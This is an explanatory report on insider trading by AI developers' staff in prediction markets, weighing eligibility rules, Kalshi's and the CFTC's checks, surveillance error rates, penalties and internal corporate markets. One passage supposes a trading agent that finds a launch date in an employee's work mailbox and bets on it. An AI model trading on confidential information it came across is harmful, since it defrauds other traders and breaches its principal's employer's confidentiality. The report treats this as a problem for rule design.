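Outsiders lose less to traders who rely on general judgement, because experts are often wrong. If informed traders are right with probability *a* instead of always, the spread in the model becomes *m*(2*a* − 1). When 10% of traders are experts who are right 70% of the time, the spread is 4 cents, compared with 10 cents if they were always right. The experts' trades still move the price in the right direction on average, and analysts with other information can afford to keep trading.

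When an employee trades on a rival's plans, the source of the information matters most. An OpenAI engineer who hears Google's launch date from a friend there has the same advantage as a Google employee, and reveals the same secret by trading. An engineer who doubts a rival's public promise because they know how often training runs fail is only using their expertise. Such traders may help correct prices that are too optimistic. *Crowds Believe in You* found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and the same could be true of companies' launch targets.

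In markets on how AI companies rank, it is hard to separate bets on a rival from bets on the employer, because an OpenAI employee can bet against Google based on OpenAI's own launch plans. General questions can have the same problem. A researcher who has seen an unreleased model score 95% can't set that aside when betting on whether any model will pass 90%. That bet is the best example of what the public could gain from letting employees trade, but it also clearly uses the employer's confidential information.

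A developer could collect some of this knowledge without public trading by running a prediction market for its own staff, as Google, Ford and Koch Industries have done. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines all three companies' markets. The developer could publish the forecasts on capabilities and accidents but not those on launch dates. Outsiders would lose no money to insiders, although an employee could still profit from sabotage. The developer would also decide which forecasts to release and would have an obvious reason to withhold the alarming ones.

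## Which eligibility rules could be enforced?

A ban on trading by employees works only if someone can tell which traders are employees. A venue knows its customers' names at best, and an employer knows its staff but not their bets. Some rules therefore depend on comparing the venue's customer list with the employer's staff list. Others, such as a low position limit for every trader, don't need either list.

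### Six possible rules

The table compares six eligibility rules for the staff of AI developers. The entries are rough judgements, because a proper test would require venues to try different rules on similar contracts.

| Rule | Accuracy lost | Manipulation by staff prevented | Privacy | Cost to run | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bets about one's employer | Little, mostly near the deadline | Most | Venue learns the employer | Moderate | Use a relative's account or another venue |
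| No bets on any AI market | Much more | Slightly more | Venue learns the employer | Low | Same |
| Blackout periods | Little | Little | Venue learns the employer | Low | Buy before the blackout |
| Advance approval | Little | Some | Employer sees the bets | High | Don't ask |
| Public disclosure of trades | Little, if staff still trade | Some | Everyone sees the bets | Low | Don't disclose |
| Low position limits | Moderate | Most | Little effect | Low | Open more accounts |

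A ban on bets about one's employer has to specify which bets count. The simplest rule covers every bet in a contest where the employer is one of the possible answers, so that an OpenAI employee can't get around the ban by betting against Google. A venue can apply this rule mechanically because the contract lists the possible answers.

A ban on trading in any AI market has a vaguer boundary, although it seems simpler. It is unclear whether it would cover a contract on Nvidia's share price or on an AI bill in Congress. It would also stop a Google advertising salesperson from betting on a Chinese developer's benchmark score, which protects nobody. Its main drawback is that it excludes researchers from markets on broad technical questions, where their judgement is most useful and they can rarely change the outcome.

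Companies often bar staff from trading shares in the weeks before quarterly results, which works because everyone knows roughly when results are due. A blackout timed to a secret launch would reveal the launch, so it would have to be timed to the contract's deadline instead. Suppose a contract covers whether a launch happens by 31 December, and employees can't trade it after 1 November. An engineer who learns on 20 October that the launch has slipped to January can still buy No. An employee who already holds No can also delay the launch during the blackout, unless the rule makes employees sell before it starts.

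Under advance approval, employees ask the company's compliance office before each bet. If a developer has 5,000 staff and one in 20 makes two requests a month, the office receives 6,000 requests a year. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,500 hours, or less than one full-time job. The harder problem is that employees can learn something from an unusual refusal. If the office normally allows bets on a supplier but refuses one, the employee may guess that a deal is coming. The office can avoid this by always refusing bets on the developer and reviewing only other bets.

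Public disclosure has a precedent in US share trading, where directors, senior executives and large shareholders generally have to report trades within two business days. In a release-date market, however, news that an OpenAI engineer had bought 5,000 Yes contracts would reveal almost as much as a launch announcement, so no developer that wanted to keep its dates secret could allow this. Disclosure makes more sense for broad questions, where it shows outsiders what experts think without revealing a particular plan.

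With a position limit of 500 contracts, an insider who buys at 10 cents can make at most $450, which is hardly worth delaying a launch for. But an honest analyst who expects to make 5 cents per contract would earn only $25, too little to pay for a day's research. Raising the limit to 5,000 contracts increases the analyst's expected profit to $250 and the insider's maximum to $4,500. Low limits therefore work better for outcomes that one person can change than for questions that take long research to answer well.

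### Whom a rule has to name

A trading ban that covers only a developer's employees is too narrow, because many other people see unreleased models or can affect a result. Banning everyone with any connection to a developer would be equally unhelpful.

| Person | Reason for concern | Suggested scope |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | They may see launch material | As for employees, until six months after the work ends |
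| Outside evaluators | They test models before release | Contracts involving any developer whose model they test |
| Benchmark staff | They can change a score or delay it | Every contract that settles on the benchmark |
| Investors | Some receive private reports | Board members and investors with access to such reports |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | They may have to prepare for a launch | Staff who work on the developer's account |
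| Household members | They hear news at home and can place bets | As for the person they live with |
| AI agents | They can trade for any of these people | As for the person or company they act for |

The list of barred traders should not include ordinary shareholders, because a saver whose index fund holds Anthropic shares has no special knowledge of Claude. A venture capitalist on a developer's board, however, may have inside information.

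One company can fall into several groups. Google competes with Anthropic, has invested in it and supplies it with computing power. A Google engineer who prepares servers for a new Claude model may know more about its launch than many of Anthropic's staff. A ban covering only Anthropic's staff would still let this engineer trade.

The household ban doesn't cover a friend who lives elsewhere. The law on tips covers some of those cases, but it requires proof that the friend knew about the breach. The household ban is much easier to apply because it depends only on whether two people share a home.

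AI agents raise a new problem for rules that depend on what an employee knew. Suppose an employee gives a trading agent access to a work mailbox and tells it to make money. The agent finds a launch date there and buys Yes. The employee may truthfully deny having known about the bet, so such a rule could fail. A better rule would treat every order from the agent as the employee's own, and would also cover agents that a developer runs inside its own systems. But an outsider's agent that uses only public information shouldn't count as an insider merely because it runs on an OpenAI model.

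### Kalshi's employer check

On 9 June 2026, Kalshi announced that it would verify customers' employers in markets with a high risk of insider trading, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kalshi to begin collecting customer employment information in some markets* (2026). Customers must name their employer before trading in those markets. Kalshi also introduced tools for whistleblowers, according to The Block's *Kalshi requires traders to disclose employers to curb insider trading* (2026).

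Before listing a market, Kalshi scores it on six points, including corporate event risk and "outcome concentration", and asks for employment details if the score is above a threshold. The Miami Herald names corporate performance, national security and major geopolitical events as the subjects most likely to trigger that request. A contract on an OpenAI release probably would, since a few people at one company decide the outcome. It is less clear whether a contract on Arena's ranking would.

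Kalshi's verification process depends largely on traders answering honestly. Quartz (2026), citing NBC News, reports that the company doesn't plan to cross-check answers unless circumstances call for an inquiry. Kalshi gave the example of a Google employee who wants to trade on a Google-related market. It can refuse the trade if the employee answers honestly, but an employee who claims to be a teacher can probably go ahead.

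The question is still useful. It lets Kalshi start by showing that a suspicious trader lied about their job, which payroll records can prove. Otherwise, Kalshi may have to show what the trader knew. The question also stops employees who didn't know the rule applied to them.

Kalshi has a better check for elections. In ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, says the company takes the names of salaried campaign staff from public filings and matches them against its customers. He says this has prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. AI developers don't publish staff lists, and professional networking sites are only a partial substitute.

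A developer could let a venue check customers against its staff list without revealing the whole list. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, lets two parties scramble their lists, compare the scrambled entries and learn only which ones match. A venue could use it to find customers whose names and birth dates appear on OpenAI's staff list, without seeing the rest of that list or giving OpenAI its own customer list. The developer would have to keep its list up to date and include contractors, and the venue would need to check each match by hand. But this method would catch far more false answers about employment than a form would.

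### What the CFTC will collect

From about 30 November 2027, US exchanges will have to ask every trader about their employer, not just those in risky markets. The CFTC approved the rule on 23 November 2026, and its requirements take effect in stages, according to Basis Desk's *CFTC Finalizes Event Contract Reporting Rule* (2026). The first stage begins 60 days after the rule's official publication. Tupikova's date for the new regime, 29 January 2027, is the start of that stage, which implies that the rule was published on 30 November 2026. The requirement on traders' identities comes last, 12 months after publication.

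| Start | What exchanges must report or publish |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2027 | Details of each trade, in public, and a report on each settlement |
| 26 July 2027 | Traders' positions |
| About 30 November 2027 | Traders' identities |

*The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026) lists the identity data as name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer, plus anyone who guarantees the account or has a financial interest of at least 10% in it. Exchanges will send the files to the CFTC every day by 9 a.m. Their settlement reports are due by noon on the next business day and must give the outcome and the data source used to determine it. The CFTC will therefore also have a record of how each AI contract was resolved.

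These data would help identify several groups on the list of covered people. The employer field identifies employees. A shared address can point to a partner or housemate, and the 10% question can reveal that an insider has funded somebody else's account, if the account's owner answers truthfully. But the employer field could miss a freelance designer, who may write "self-employed".

The CFTC can also combine files from different exchanges. An employee with 5,000 contracts on Kalshi and 5,000 on Polymarket US might not stand out to either exchange, but the CFTC could see both positions. When it proposed the rule in July, the CFTC gave surveillance across exchanges as one reason for collecting the data, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*.

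The position reports matter less for AI contracts because the proposal's large-position rules applied only to traders holding at least 125,000 contracts. An employee with 20,000 contracts on a release date would be far below that threshold, as would almost everyone in a small AI market.

The loss of privacy falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. The proposal required exchanges to keep the data for at least five years after a contract ends. Anyone who stole the files could learn who bets, where they live and where they work. That is a large risk for a $20 bet on a leaderboard, and it strengthens the case for deleting details after the required period unless they are still useful to an investigation.

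### False alarms

Suppose a venue has 10,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to insiders. Its surveillance test flags 90% of the insiders and 1% of everyone else.

| | Insiders | Other traders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts | 20 | 9,980 |
| Flagged | 18 | About 100 |
| Not flagged | 2 | About 9,880 |

Despite the test's apparent accuracy, only 18 of the 118 flagged accounts, or 15%, belong to insiders, because honest traders far outnumber them. Investigating all 118 would also be a lot of work. Kalshi opened a little over 200 investigations in 2025, although it told ABC News that it had passed that number in the first quarter of 2026.

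A stricter test wrongly flags fewer honest traders but misses more insiders. If it catches half of the insiders and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest traders, it flags ten insiders and about ten honest traders, and misses the other ten insiders. It is still a better basis for delaying a payout than the first test.

Using employment data can work better than a stricter threshold. Suppose 210 accounts belong to people who truthfully say they work for a company named in the contract, and ten of them are insiders. Among those accounts, the original test flags nine insiders and two other employees, so 82% of the flags are correct. The other ten insiders have lied about their jobs or used someone else's account, and finding them still means searching through about 100 false flags. The venue should investigate the flagged accounts of declared employees first.

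Repeated testing increases the risk of false flags. If a venue tests an honest trader separately in 50 markets, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, the trader has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. The most active traders, including the analysts whose work makes prices accurate, would be flagged most often. A flag should therefore lead to questions about the trade, but it shouldn't be enough to freeze an account or tell the trader's employer.

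### How large a penalty has to be

Let *G* be what an insider gains from a bet, *F* the penalty on top of repaying the gain, and *c* the chance of getting caught. The insider expects to lose money if

*F* > *G*(1 − *c*) / *c*.

If a trader stands to gain $14,000 by breaking the rules and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $14,000, on top of forfeiting the gain, to deter the trade. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $126,000. Better detection therefore allows much smaller fines to deter the same trade.

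Kalshi's penalties can be several times the size of the bet. A congressional candidate in Texas who bought less than $100 in contracts on his own race accepted a $784 penalty and a five-year suspension, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That should deter small bets, but $784 would mean little to an engineer who expected to make $14,000. Losing a job at an AI developer would cost far more, so the threat of dismissal probably deters more than any penalty a venue can impose by itself.

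Penalties can also help the people who lost money. Kalshi referred trades by the former congressman George Santos to the CFTC and is pursuing its own case. Hong (2026) reports in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* that Kalshi will try to reimburse affected traders if it recovers any money. An exchange can identify from its records who took the other side of each trade, though in a small market much of the compensation might go to professional market makers.

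### Pseudonymous wallets and offshore venues

None of the CFTC's new reporting duties apply to Polymarket's main site, which isn't a registered US exchange. This is a large gap for AI contracts because Polymarket's leaderboard contests drew roughly 17 times as much trading as Kalshi's in the fifteen months to October 2026, even though Kalshi is much larger overall.

On the main site, a trader needs only a wallet, and one person can create as many as they like. A limit of 500 contracts per wallet would therefore do little to restrict one person's holdings, since someone with 40 wallets could hold 20,000. A ban on employees would also be hard to enforce because a wallet doesn't identify its owner or their employer. The site directs American visitors to its US venue, but people can disguise their location, and many employees of AI developers live in other countries.

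Pseudonymous trades can be traced, because anyone can follow the money in and out of a wallet. Traders usually have to convert their winnings into ordinary currency to spend them, often through a company that checks identities. An investigator with legal powers can ask that company for a name. This takes time, so although it is practical for a suspected $1 million scheme, it probably isn't for a $2,000 bet.

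Strict rules on Kalshi may also send some insiders to offshore venues. Kalshi's other customers would still benefit because they would lose less to insiders, but total insider trading might fall only slightly. An employer's ban avoids this problem because it applies to employees on every venue. The employer can't see its employees' bets, but it can investigate when a wallet's trades match its launch calendar, and it can dismiss an employee without a court case.

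### Using employees' knowledge without open trading

A developer can run a market that only its staff may enter, like those Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied at Google, Ford and a third company they call "Firm X". Those markets had few traders and weak rewards, but the mean squared error of their forecasts was as much as 25% lower than that of the companies' experts. A 25% reduction in mean squared error means the typical error was about 13% smaller.

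Google's internal market was too optimistic, and a developer that asks its own staff about launch dates could see the same bias. The bias shrank over time. Experienced and successful traders bet against it, while less skilled traders tended to leave. An AI developer would probably need to run its market for a year or more before outsiders could judge how far to trust it, and staff would need to know that managers couldn't see their individual bets.

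Employees could also publish forecasts without betting on them. A researcher might write, "I work at OpenAI, and I think there is a 60% chance that a public model will pass this test by June." If a site collected such forecasts, readers could compare those from developers' staff with everyone else's and later check how accurate each group was. Nobody would lose money to an insider. But researchers would have little reason to spend time on unpaid forecasts, and a company might encourage its staff to publish flattering ones. Staff would still have to keep confidential facts out of their forecasts.

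A more complicated option is to give insiders and outsiders separate pools on the same question. Outsiders could see the insiders' price but wouldn't trade against them. However, if everyone in the insiders' pool knows the answer, nobody will take the losing side, so a sponsor would have to pay for the trading.

Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a computer program offers to buy and sell at a price that moves with each trade. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, where *b* is an amount the sponsor chooses. If *b* is $1,000, the sponsor can lose up to $693. An insider who raises the price from 50% to 90% makes $588 if the answer is Yes and loses $1,609 if it is No, so bluffing is expensive. The sponsor might get a good forecast for less than the price of one expert review, at no cost to outsiders.

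Insiders could still cheat across the two pools. An employee could spend a few hundred dollars to push the insiders' price down, wait for outsiders to follow, and buy cheaply in the outsiders' pool through a friend's account. The sponsor's limit doesn't cap the profit from that second trade. Separate pools would also reveal launch plans as clearly as open trading does, so they suit only questions that don't depend on a company's secrets.

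### How Metaculus and Manifold treat insiders

Manifold allows insider trading and lets users bet on questions they create. These rules are easier to defend because Manifold uses play money. An insider with a large balance can move the price substantially, which makes the forecast more accurate if the insider is honest. Question creators are a greater danger because they may bet on an answer and then decide it.

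Metaculus generally lets people forecast on their employer's products too, although a tournament with cash prizes can limit who may win. But Metaculus makes less use of what an insider knows, because its main forecast is a median that gives extra weight to recent entries. If 100 people put the chance of a launch at around 40% and one OpenAI engineer enters 99%, the median hardly moves. Nobody else can tell that the engineer's entry deserves more attention unless the engineer explains it in a comment, which could breach confidentiality even with no money at stake.
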